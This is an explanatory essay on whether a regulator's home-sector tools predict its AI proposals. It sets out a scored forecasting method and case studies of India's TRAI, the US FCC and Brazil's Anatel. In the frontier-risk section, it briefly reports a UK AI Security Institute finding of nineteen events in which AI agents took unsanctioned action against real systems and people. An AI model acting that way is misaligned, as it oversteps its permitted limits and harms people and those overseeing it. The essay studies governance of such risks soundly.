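# How a regulator's home sector shapes the AI rules it proposes

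## Regulators, their tools and frontier AI risk

A single AI chatbot can fall under several regulators, each of which treats it as a different kind of thing. When a bank uses the chatbot to answer customers, the bank's supervisor treats it as another model the bank must control. A data protection authority looks at the personal data in its inputs and outputs. A medical-device regulator may classify it as a medical device if the company behind it offers it for diagnosing illness. A competition authority is concerned with that company's market position and hardly at all with the chatbot's answers. If someone connects the chatbot to a phone line and has it dial strangers, the telecom regulator treats it as a source of phone calls.

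Governments created these agencies for purposes other than regulating AI. A regulator's home sector is the field it was created to oversee, and its legacy tools are the powers and procedures it already used there, such as licensing or bank examination. All five kinds of regulator have now issued rules, proposals, guidance or studies on AI. Could someone who knows a regulator's legacy tools predict its AI proposal? And do those tools address the gravest risks from the most capable AI models, such as help with building weapons?

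Agencies with limited capacity will probably regulate AI with the powers they already have. *From principles to practice*, by Borgogno and Perrazzelli of the Bank of Italy (2025), points out that such agencies have to put their core tasks ahead of exploratory work on new technology. The paper also says that they often lack the mechanisms and expertise to prevent misuse of AI, so their existing powers may not be enough to address frontier AI risk.

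### What each regulator was created to prevent

Telecom regulators have dealt with interference since the early days of radio. Two stations broadcasting on the same frequency in the same town drown each other out, so the regulator licenses one to use that frequency, at a set power and from a set mast, and keeps others off it. Mobile phone companies hold similar rights over wider bands, which they often buy at government auctions. Under this spectrum-style allocation, the government rations a scarce resource through exclusive or limited rights. Telecom regulators also protect people who receive calls. In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires callers to get consent before most calls that play a recorded voice to a cellphone, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the detailed rules.

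Financial supervisors worry about bank failures because banks make long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time, and one bank's failure can spread to others. Prudential supervision is ongoing oversight meant to keep financial firms and the financial system sound. The supervisor sets how much capital a bank must hold and sends examiners to check its books. If they find that a bank has lent heavily to office developers based on optimistic valuations, they can press it to hold more capital or lend less.

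Examiners also check the statistical models that banks use to estimate, for instance, how many mortgage borrowers will default, because a bad model can lead to poor decisions throughout the bank. The rules that banks follow to validate, document and monitor these models are called model risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, revised its guidance on model risk management in April 2026, together with two other agencies. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates.

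Competition authorities try to stop firms from gaining or abusing so much market power that customers lose any real choice. Under merger control, the authority reviews a large merger, usually before it goes through, and can block it or attach conditions. In 2019 the British authority blocked a merger between Sainsbury's and Asda, two of the country's largest supermarket chains. A market study is a milder tool, in which the authority investigates why a market seems to work badly, such as why funerals have become so expensive, and publishes its findings without accusing any firm of breaking the law. The study does not itself change anyone's legal duties, though stronger action may follow.

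Data protection authorities try to stop organisations from using information about people without good reason or proper care. European Union law requires a lawful basis for every use of personal data, and consent is one of six. An online shop can use a customer's address to deliver a parcel because it could not fulfil the contract otherwise. To pass the address to an advertiser, the shop needs a separate basis, which will probably be the customer's consent. The authorities investigate complaints, order organisations to stop using data, and impose fines.

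Medical-device regulators exist because patients cannot tell a safe pacemaker from a dangerous one. Manufacturers of riskier devices must satisfy the regulator before selling them, and the evidence they need grows with the risk, from very little for a tongue depressor to a great deal for a pacemaker. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, the purpose the manufacturer claims for it. A wristband sensor that counts heartbeats during a run is a fitness product, but it is a medical device if its maker sells it for detecting a heart-rhythm disorder.

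US law excludes some software from the medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, including electronic patient records and some programs that give recommendations to health professionals who can check the basis for themselves. Developers can struggle to tell whether their software is a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA said in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that chatbots that diagnose or treat mental health conditions may be devices. In its marketing, OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that draws on users' own health records, is not meant for diagnosis. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that such a disclaimer is not enough to escape FDA regulation.

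Each legacy tool has a trigger (the event or fact that makes a duty apply) and an addressee (the person or firm that has the duty).

| Regulator | Typical trigger | Typical addressee |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | Use of a radio frequency; a call with a recorded or artificial voice | Licence holder; caller |
| Financial | A bank's use of a model in its business | The bank |
| Competition | A planned merger; signs of abuse of market power | The merging firms; the dominant firm |
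| Data protection | Use of personal data; a data breach | The organisation that decides how and why to use the data |
| Medical device | Sale for a medical use | The manufacturer |

A regulator's home sector usually gives it more than one tool, so predicting its AI rules from its sector is harder than it may look. Borgogno and Perrazzelli think telecom authorities have a stake in AI-driven selling of financial services because the service depends on internet infrastructure. Telecom regulators also oversee consent to phone calls, which is a very different issue.

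### Developers and deployers

The developer of an AI model is the company that trains it, and the deployer is the company that uses it in a product or service. OpenAI is both when it offers ChatGPT to the public. When a bank or hospital builds a service on OpenAI's model, OpenAI is the developer and the bank or hospital is the deployer.

Most of the addressees in the table are deployers, or would be if AI were involved. The FDA's 2024 paper shows how this happens. A foundation model can serve many different tasks, and according to the FDA, companies typically do not create one for an individual product or intend it for use as a medical device. Other companies usually adapt it to medical products. The same foundation model could underlie both a program that identifies tumour tissue and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. The FDA places duties on whoever sells those two products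 for medical use, and the developer of the foundation model can stay outside the process.

This leaves device makers responsible for a model they did not build and may not be able to inspect. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that developers differ in how much they disclose about training data, architecture and evaluation methods. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a partial remedy the FDA has suggested, in which a developer could file confidential information about its model with the agency and device makers could refer to that file in their own applications.

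### Binding law, soft law and proposals

Regulators' documents on AI differ greatly in legal force, and news reports often blur the differences. Binding law creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce. Soft law consists of non-binding guidance and codes, which a supervisor may still press firms to follow. Soft law is more common in this field. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined provisions relevant to general-purpose AI outside the United States and China and found only 22 percent of them in binding law.

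The OCC's model risk guidance is an especially mild form of soft law. It contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC has stated that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because the agencies considered both too new and too fast-moving. As of April 2026, a bank's chatbot therefore did not count as a "model" under the guidance.

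In November the OCC (2026) addressed what it had previously left out by issuing a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI. The framework covers customer service, among other activities. It supplements existing practice on model risk rather than creating a separate regime for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it also does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. Still, banks that know the framework will probably prepare answers for their examiners.

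In February 2024 the FCC's commissioners ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the 1991 Act. Unlike a proposed rule, the ruling interpreted a law already in force, and callers needed consent from then on. The headline of the FCC's news release, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", overstated the ruling's effect. Calls with AI voices remained legal but were subject to the same restrictions as calls with other artificial or recorded voices, as the law firm Wiley noted in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024).

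Six months later the commissioners proposed going further. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) would require callers to disclose at the start of each call that they are using an AI-generated voice. The proposal binds nobody until the agency adopts a final rule. It also stays within the old statute, which covers only outbound calls, so it would not apply to a chatbot that answers a company's customer-service line.

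Regulators can also loosen existing rules. In October 2026 the FCC was taking comments on a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organisations use recorded or AI voices in unsolicited calls to cellphones (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*).

Discussion papers and advisory reports are even further from law. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, but warned explicitly that the paper was neither draft nor final guidance. The agency took no position on whether it already has the legal authority for the approaches it discussed. Such a paper is reasonably good evidence of how a regulator is thinking, but poor evidence of what companies will have to do.

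### Frontier models and frontier risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the set changes as better models appear, legislators have mostly relied on a measurable criterion, the amount of computation used in training. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act has a related category, general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that it includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Schwab and colleagues stress that a model can be general-purpose without being near the frontier.

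Frontier risk is severe harm that a frontier model could cause or enable. It includes large cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control, where people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. Some of this risk is no longer theoretical. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Schwab and colleagues cite this episode.

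Oversight by sector is poorly suited to these risks because a model acquires its capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. Since one model serves many purposes, the capabilities are, in Schwab and colleagues' words, "not visible from any single application". A competent examiner of the bank's chatbot would check whether it misstates fees, leaks account details or moves money without permission. If the underlying model could also find exploitable flaws in the software that runs power grids, nothing in the bank's records would reveal it, because customers do not ask their bank about power grids. A medical-device reviewer looking at a different product built on the same model would be no better placed, so both could do their jobs well and still miss the capability.

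The OCC's November framework is an unusually clear example of the mismatch between a bank regulator's tools and frontier AI risk. Examiners may classify a system's risk by the potential consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank gives it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-following program that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. This seems right for the safety of a bank, but much of frontier risk comes from sophistication, and a low rating for the drafting assistant is not evidence of what the same model could do if someone else used it.

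Sector regulators have some authority over frontier developers. Data protection authorities can get involved because developers often train on personal data, and competition authorities can get involved when developers merge with or buy other companies. But authority over a company doesn't necessarily let a regulator address the risks its models pose. An order about the lawful basis for training data, for example, could leave a model's ability to write malicious software unchanged. Borgogno and Perrazzelli note that banks depend on a concentrated market for cloud services and ready-made models, so a failure at one supplier could hit many banks together. A financial supervisor has good reason to investigate this, but it would be examining the banks' resilience and only incidentally the model.

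A regulator might therefore behave just as its history suggests and still leave frontier risk untouched, in which case that risk would have to be addressed through laws aimed at developers, such as California's. American regulators look predictable so far, since the FCC turned to consent and the OCC to bank examination. But examples picked after the fact prove little, and a fair test has to specify in advance what would count as a wrong prediction.

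## How to predict a regulator's AI proposal from its existing powers

To test whether a regulator's powers predict its AI proposal, a forecaster lists those powers and writes down a prediction based on them before reading the actual proposal, then scores how closely the two match.

### Writing the prediction first

The list of powers should cover those the regulator held before it took up AI, and how often it used each one. Statutes, annual reports and enforcement records from before that point are good sources. A cut-off at the end of 2021 works for most regulators, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FDA needs an earlier cut-off because it was already publishing plans for AI in medical devices by the end of 2021.

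A checklist by the political scientist Christopher Hood helps at this stage. He argued that governments have four basic tools, according to *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017) by IPPA, an association of public policy scholars. They are nodality (a central place in information networks), authority (legal power to command or forbid), treasure (money) and organisational capacity (staff, buildings and equipment). A market study relies mostly on nodality, and blocking a merger requires authority.

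Hood's four categories are too broad for predicting a proposal. Radio licences and limits on recorded calls both rest on authority, and a forecaster who predicted only "authority" would be right about nearly every regulator. Scholars do not agree on a finer list, so the forecaster has to choose one and use it consistently. Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!* compares several, including Hood's 25 sub-categories and another list that begins with mandates and inducements.

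The written prediction should include a date and the outcomes that would prove it wrong. Predictions are often too vague to be proved wrong, such as "the bank supervisor will use its supervisory powers". A better version is "the supervisor will tell banks to validate AI models before using them, and will check the records during examinations". That would be wrong if, for example, the supervisor asked to approve each model itself.

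### Scoring four parts separately

The forecaster then scores the prediction as a hit or a miss on each of four parts of the proposal: the instrument, the trigger, the addressee and the institutional form. The instrument is what the regulator does or requires, such as a licence, a disclosure or an inspection. The institutional form is which body runs the rule and whether it needs a new mandate or a new unit to do so. Ideally, someone who has not seen the prediction classifies the real proposal.

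A single overall score would hide cases where a regulator keeps one part and changes another. For instance, Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial firms to file reports when suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. The authority kept its existing reporting channel but adapted the trigger. Schwab and colleagues treat this as an exception, because a borrowed channel usually keeps its original trigger. Even a severe AI incident may therefore trigger no reporting duty if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

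Legislators can also change what triggers a duty. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the frontier laws in California and New York tie their heavier duties more to characteristics of the developer than to the technical product. Someone who expected a product-based rule would be wrong about the trigger, even if they correctly predicted that developers would have to file reports.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) provides a scale that can be used for the institutional form. Policies that rely on existing bodies without clearly expanding their mandate or resources for AI rank near the bottom, and policies that give a specific body a defined mandate rank higher. The scale measures quality, however, while a forecaster is measuring carry-over, the reuse of a legacy tool for AI. A regulator that simply adds AI to its staff's existing work would score low but would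 be a clear case of carry-over.

### Predictions for the five sectors

| Regulator | Instrument | Trigger | Addressee | Institutional form | A clear miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | Consent and disclosure | A call or message that uses AI | The caller or sender | Existing regulator | Limited licences for computing power |
| Financial | Validation and records, with checks by examiners | A supervised firm's use of AI | The bank or insurer | Existing supervisor | Supervisor's approval of each model before use |
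| Competition | Market studies and merger review | A deal, or signs of market power | Large AI and cloud companies | Existing authority | Safety tests regardless of market power |
| Data protection | Lawful-basis requirements, with orders and fines | Use of personal data in training or operation | The organisation that decides how and why to use the data | Existing authority | Duties on AI that uses no personal data |
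| Medical device | Review of evidence before sale, scaled to risk | Intended medical use | The product's manufacturer | Existing regulator | Review of a general-purpose model with no medical claim |

These predictions are based partly on existing documents from the FCC, the OCC and the FDA, so those documents cannot count as evidence for them. A fair test needs proposals from regulators outside the United States, or later proposals.

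The telecom row is the most doubtful, because a telecom regulator could reuse either its power to allocate spectrum or its rules on consent to calls. Consent seems the better guess, since AI voices reach people through phone calls. Allocation fits less well because, although computing power is scarce, one company's data centre does not interfere with another's the way radio stations can. If a telecom regulator proposed rationing computing power, many people would say its history with spectrum explained the idea, but the prediction should still count as a miss because it was consent.

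### Why regulators might reuse their tools

An agency can act only within the law that created it, and that alone could produce a lot of carry-over from its existing rules to its AI proposals. In *Old Statutes, New Problems*, Freeman and Spence (2014) studied how US environmental and energy agencies applied ageing statutes to problems such as climate change. They found that the agencies acted strategically, taking the courts and their political overseers into account. Agencies sometimes interpreted their statutes to expand their jurisdiction and sometimes deliberately narrowed it.

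The FCC has run into this limit before. According to *Institutional Gridlock* (The Regulatory Review, 2020), it "shoehorned" its open-internet order into a statute that Congress had not revised since 1996. In 2014 an appeals court rejected an earlier version of the rules because only common carriers, such as telephone networks, have to meet such requirements, and the FCC had not classified broadband providers as common carriers.

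American agencies now have even less freedom to interpret their statutes broadly. The Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of law in its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recounts. The courts have also increasingly limited agency power over issues of broad public significance. US regulators will probably keep closer to the wording of their statutes than the agencies Freeman and Spence studied.

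Readers can easily mistake a legal limit of this kind for a regulator's habit of mind. The FCC's 2024 robocall proposal leaves out chatbots that answer incoming calls, but the statute does too, so the omission is little evidence of how FCC staff think. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is better evidence of habit, because the agency left open the question of its legal authority. The best evidence would be a regulator's request to the legislature for new powers, because the old statute would no longer limit what the regulator could propose.

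Where the law leaves a choice, staff expertise may still favour the tool the regulator already uses. In *Bureaucracy*, which covers agencies from the military to public schools, Wilson (1989) argued that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), he thought front-line staff define that culture through their daily work, while executives guard the agency's turf and autonomy. A regulator whose front-line staff are examiners will probably propose something examiners can do.

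Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, gives a more general reason. In an increasing-returns process, each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more attractive. Pierson takes four causes from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology:

- A new system is expensive to set up.
- People get better at a system by using it.
- A system is often worth more when others use it too.
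- People tend to back the option they expect to win.

Bank examination fits the first three well. Supervisors have already paid to train examiners, the examiners have learned where to look for problems, and banks have built compliance departments around the examiners' questions. Switching to laboratory tests of AI models would waste much of that investment. A company might have to switch anyway if a competitor had a better method, but as Pierson points out, political institutions rarely face competitors that can take their customers.

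Pierson illustrates path dependence with an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The early draws are largely luck but have a lasting effect, and the final mix could be almost anything. A regulator with decades of practice is like a nearly full urn, so its next move should be fairly predictable. A brand-new AI agency is like the urn with two balls, and path dependence gives no way to predict which tools it will settle on.

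Regulators also have an incentive to use the channels through which they already supervise firms. Schwab and colleagues studied AI guidance for financial firms in several countries, based on laws ranging from money laundering to consumer protection. They argue that the guidance gets its force mainly from the supervisory relationship. The firms are already on the regulator's register, and one that ignores the guidance can expect the supervisor to raise it at their next contact. This relationship also gives regulators a reason to address the firms they know instead of AI developers they have never supervised.

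The last reason is defence of reputation or territory. Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the FDA, that the agency's reputation has been the main source of its power and also one of its ultimate constraints. He told the Harvard Gazette (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010) that the public finds this reputation compelling because people believe the agency has kept them safe. Such an agency has reason to claim authority over medical AI, but also to stay away from products it cannot evaluate. Since reputation can explain either choice after the fact, it seems the least useful of these reasons for forecasting. A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology (*Drug Kingpin*) admired Carpenter's history but found it less useful for understanding "what makes regulators tick".

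A regulator's territory gives a somewhat clearer prediction of its proposal. Ellison (1995) argues in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy* that an agency's autonomy explains its behaviour better than its power does. A regulator that values its autonomy would probably resist a new AI agency with authority over the same firms and offer to do the work itself.

Scholars have sometimes accepted plausible theories like these too easily. Graham Allison's 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis popularised the idea that governments act largely through their organisations' routines. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) found that scholars had paid surprisingly little attention to the internal logic of his models. They concluded that the models needed substantial reformulation.

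### Rival explanations

A prediction based on a regulator's existing tools can come true for other reasons, such as national politics. If politics dominates, regulators in the same country should shift in the same direction whatever their sectors, and change course after elections. Bank supervisors in different countries should also differ more from each other than from other agencies in their own countries. Politics affected the vocabulary of the OCC's November framework ("Super Intelligence") more than its regulatory tool, which is still bank examination.

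Regulators may also copy the EU's AI Act. One sign of this is an EU category that has no basis in the regulator's own statutes, such as a special tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Copying is harder to identify in medical-device rules because the Act took much of its design from EU product-safety law, which also shaped the EU's medical-device rules. The two can therefore look alike even without copying.

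EU rules could also spread through companies, though Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about this. After the EU passed its data protection law, many firms rebuilt their data systems to comply and had no reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. Some doubt that AI rules will spread the same way, because an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the fuller documentation only in Europe. Others point out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, which would be costly to vary by market. Either way, a company following EU rules worldwide is not evidence that a regulator elsewhere has copied them.

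Industry pressure could also explain a regulator's proposal. Scholars worry about regulatory capture, in which firms bend a regulator to their own interests, and *Regulating by Repute*, a review essay on Carpenter's book, presents his history as a reason to trust regulators despite that risk. A forecaster can look for pressure by comparing the draft and final rules with what companies requested in between. Correctly predicting a proposal from the regulator's existing powers does not rule pressure out. Banks, for example, might lobby for model validation because their compliance staff already know how to do it.

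Selection is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A government may give AI work to an agency because that agency already has the power the government wants to use. If ministers decide on inspections and then choose an agency with inspectors, the tool will match the agency even though the agency's habits had no influence on the choice. Records of the debate may show which decision came first, but the best evidence comes from cases where governments gave the same task to different regulators. This problem matters little when forecasting a known agency's proposal, but much more when predicting whether moving AI oversight to another agency would change the rules.

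### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster predicts whether each of 40 AI proposals will use disclosure, inspection or prior approval. The forecaster gets 24 right, or 60 percent.

Some of those hits would have happened by luck. Say the forecaster predicted disclosure 20 times and the other two instruments 10 times each, while the regulators chose disclosure 16 times and the others 12 times each. If someone shuffled the predictions at random among the proposals, the expected share of matches would be:

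(20/40 × 16/40) + (10/40 × 12/40) + (10/40 × 12/40) = 0.35

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (0.60 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.38

The psychologist Jacob Cohen defined kappa as "the proportion of chance-expected disagreements which do not occur" (quoted in *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering*, 2020). Here, random shuffling would produce 26 misses on average. The forecaster made 16, avoiding 10 of the 26.

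A result of 0.38 is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale but only "minimal" on McHugh's stricter one, as *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* shows. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* notes that Landis and Koch themselves described their cut-offs as arbitrary.

The figure is also imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.62, using the standard-error formula in *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials*, a study of hearing tests in infants. The relationship is unlikely to be due to luck alone, but it could be weak or fairly strong. The formula treats the 40 proposals as independent. If ten of them came from one agency, or several regulators copied the same text, the uncertainty would be larger.

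If a forecaster chooses only the cases that fit, no statistic can correct the bias. The sample should include every AI document that a fixed list of regulators issued between two dates, and it should record the regulators that issued nothing. Schwab and colleagues set a good example when they counted rules in twenty jurisdictions and recorded an absence only after a full search.

Percentages can also mislead when one outcome is very common. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army's weather service, claimed that 96.6 percent of his tornado forecasts were correct. A critic, G. K. Gilbert, pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2 percent. Finley did have some skill, since his forecasts were a 36 percent improvement over chance, according to *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR. That score is calculated the same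 way as kappa.

Predictions of institutional form are likely to have Finley's problem, because regulators rarely propose to hand their work to someone else. If 38 of the 40 proposals kept the existing regulator in charge, a forecaster who always predicted that would be right 95 percent of the time but have a kappa of zero. Some statisticians prefer another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, for such lopsided data, but *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that AC1 uses a different model of chance, so it is not simply a corrected version of kappa.

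Random shuffling is a weak baseline. Guessing disclosure every time would get 16 of the 40 instruments right, or 40 percent, with no knowledge of any regulator. A stronger baseline would be the predictions of someone who knows each regulator's country and the text of the EU's AI Act, but nothing about its home sector. If that person also got 24 right, the list of legacy tools would have added nothing to the overall score, and the forecaster would have to look at the proposals on which the two sets of predictions differed.

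## What telecom regulators propose for AI

India offers a fairer test of the telecom prediction than the United States because the prediction was not based on any Indian documents. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published its AI recommendations in July 2023, and they cover far more than phone calls.

In June 2019, India's Department of Telecommunications asked how AI and large datasets could improve service quality, spectrum management, and the security and reliability of networks. Three years later, TRAI issued a consultation paper that widened the subject to the whole economy. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023), the regulator concluded that a framework for telecom could not stand alone and proposed a common one for all sectors.

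### An AI authority for every sector

TRAI recommended a statutory body called the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India (AIDAI). Companies would have to meet legally binding duties before putting AI into high-risk uses that directly affect people, such as those in credit, healthcare and law enforcement. Limited-risk uses would face lighter requirements, such as transparency, and minimal-risk uses would have few rules or none.

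Requiring compliance before deployment only loosely resembles licensing. The government grants a telecom licence to a particular company and can take it away, whereas AIDAI's proposed functions do not include issuing permits. The risk tiers probably came from the European Commission's AI Act, proposed in April 2021, which set strict duties for uses such as education, employment and credit, and transparency duties for chatbots. TRAI discussed that draft, and its own tiers look very similar. Nothing in Indian telecom law sorts services this way, so TRAI seems more likely to have copied the tiers from the draft than to have carried them over from telecom regulation.

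The proposal for test laboratories has a clearer telecom origin. India's Telecom Engineering Centre already sets standards for telecom equipment and handles its testing and certification. TRAI suggested that the centre could also accredit laboratories to test AI products, with other regulators helping to design schemes for sectors such as healthcare and cars. Many commenters thought it was too early for accreditation, and one warned that it could keep start-ups out of the market. TRAI kept the idea, but only as something for AIDAI to coordinate and make recommendations on.

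TRAI was aware of frontier risk. It quoted the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and it listed "existential risks from future super-intelligence" among the problems outside any existing agency's jurisdiction. But its framework classifies AI by use. In an illustrative matrix, TRAI used chatbots as its example of low risk and applied only one of its five principles to them: transparency and explainability. The principle of robustness, security and safety applied only to high-risk uses. Since companies usually offer their most capable models to the public as chatbots, a frontier model could easily be subject to the fewest principles.

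TRAI offered the matrix only as a suggestion. It also wanted its principles to apply from design and development onwards, which could bring in developers, and it recommended that India help set up an international AI agency. But the proposal would not impose any duty based on a model's capabilities.

### TRAI's offer to do the job itself

TRAI described AIDAI as independent but wanted to do AIDAI's work itself. It argued that too many statutory bodies would cause confusion, and that "organically the work of AIDAI should be entrusted to TRAI" once Parliament had amended TRAI's statute. The press release that TRAI (2023) issued the same day omits this, although the law firm Majmudar & Partners included it in a summary for Legal 500. A forecaster who read only the press release would wrongly record a proposal for a new agency.

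The new authority would also have looked a lot like TRAI. *The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997* separates matters on which TRAI can only make recommendations from functions it carries out itself. TRAI proposed a similar division of work for AIDAI.

| | TRAI under its statute | AIDAI as TRAI proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts itself | Enforces licence terms; sets service-quality standards; sets the terms on which networks connect | Writes AI regulations; defines principles of responsible AI and where they apply |
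| Only recommends | Licence terms and revocation; entry of new operators; spectrum management | Enforcement framework; accreditation of test laboratories; AI infrastructure; data-sharing rules |
| Stated aims | "Orderly growth" of telecom; protecting consumers and service providers | "Orderly growth" of AI; protecting consumers |
| Openness | Must ensure transparency | Must consult openly on decisions and recommendations |

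TRAI and AIDAI differ most in their enforcement powers. TRAI can make operators comply with their licences, but AIDAI would only monitor and make recommendations on enforcing AI rules. AIDAI's long list of data functions comes from an earlier proposal, the Data Digitization and Monetization Council, which TRAI put forward in November 2022. Eight months later, TRAI renamed the proposed council AIDAI and added AI regulation to its work.

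The statute also makes it harder to predict that TRAI would propose licensing or spectrum-style allocation for AI. The Indian government grants telecom licences and is not bound by TRAI's recommendations on licensing and spectrum, so TRAI has mostly been an adviser in both areas.

### What India has done since

India has not created AIDAI. TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said in August 2025 that the government was still reviewing the recommendations, according to ANI's *TRAI's AI recommendations under govt review; MeitY engages academia on trustworthy AI* (2025).

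By then the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had appointed its own committee, which took a different approach. The government's press office, PIB, summarised the result in *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). The committee thought existing laws could deal with many AI risks, and it proposed new laws only as a long-term step. It recommended an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across government, a committee of experts to advise the group, and adequate resources for the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which would do research and develop tests. But it also named loss of control as a risk and recommended mandatory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors.

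TRAI's proposals on spam were more successful. In 2023 it asked for changes to telegraph law and operators' licences so that it could direct phone companies to automatically monitor bulk messages for suspicious patterns. In September 2026 it amended its anti-spam regulations. Phone companies must now identify numbers that are probably sending spam and share them with each other, and the rules also cover automated calls (Deccan Chronicle, *TRAI Tightens Anti-Spam Rules, Brings AI-based Detection, Automated Calls Under Framework*, 2026).

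The companies must also act on phone numbers that their AI systems flag, even if no customer has complained, according to Kumar, in *Trai Orders Telecom Firms To Act Against AI-Flagged Spammers Without Consumer Complaints*. They must verify the sender, repeat its identity checks and disconnect repeat offenders. Dropping the need for a complaint matters because flags far outnumber complaints. Mehta (2026), in *TRAI cracks down on spam calls*, reported that AI systems had flagged 19.9 billion suspected spam communications while the regulator had received about 1.5 million complaints, or roughly 13,000 flags per complaint.

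These rules treat AI as a tool for phone companies and specify when the companies must act on its results. The regulator did not need a new agency to write them, which is probably one reason they are in force and AIDAI has not been set up.

### Consent to calls in the United States

In the United States, the FCC applied its existing consent requirement for robocalls to AI-generated voices. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice that discouraged them from taking part. Less than three weeks later, the FCC ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covers such voices. Congress wrote the Act's phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" long before anyone could clone a voice from a short recording, but the commissioners reasoned that cloning artificially simulates a human voice.

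The ruling carried over the old rule's instrument (consent), trigger (a call) and addressee (the caller) unchanged. It puts no duty on the company that develops the voice-cloning model. Even the $6 million fine that the FCC later imposed on Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, rested on a different old rule, which bans disguising the number a call comes from.

The ruling still applied in October 2026, when Swenson reported on the Club for Growth's request for looser limits on political robocalls. If the commissioners grant the request, political callers will be freer to use AI voices, but the 2024 reading of "artificial" could remain unchanged.

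The ruling also shows that consent requirements exist outside data protection law. Under the 1991 Act, a person consents to receiving a certain kind of call, whether or not the caller holds any other information about them. A forecaster therefore cannot infer from the word "consent" which kind of regulator wrote an AI proposal, but what triggers the requirement is a better clue.

### Data centres in Brazil

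Brazil's telecom regulator, Anatel, used a third tool, product approval. It already checked that telecom products met technical requirements before approving them, a process called conformity assessment. In 2025 it extended this process to data centres that form part of telecom networks, and in December it published draft requirements for comment (Carvalhaes, Gomes and colleagues, 2025).

The operator of such a data centre, which could be a phone company or a supplier whose facilities the phone company uses, would have to submit a description of the project and a policy for identifying and treating risks. Auditors accredited by Anatel would then assess the site. The draft gave everyone a year to prepare after publication of the final requirements.

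This is hardly an AI proposal. The duty applies to data centres that host the core systems of a telecom service, store data the service needs, or perform network functions for it. It would cover a modest site that kept a mobile network running but not a huge one that only trained AI models. If a cloud company did both kinds of work in one building, the audit would be meant to protect the phone service. Auditors might check the backup power and security that the AI developer also depends on, but they would have no reason to examine its models.

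Anatel was less ambitious than TRAI, which tried to expand its jurisdiction over AI. According to a bulletin by the law firm Lefosse (2026), Anatel supported a government bill to create a national AI system coordinated by the country's data protection agency, but wanted the bill to preserve and strengthen the powers of agencies like itself within their own sectors. Both regulators defended their existing jurisdiction, as Ellison's work on agency autonomy would suggest.

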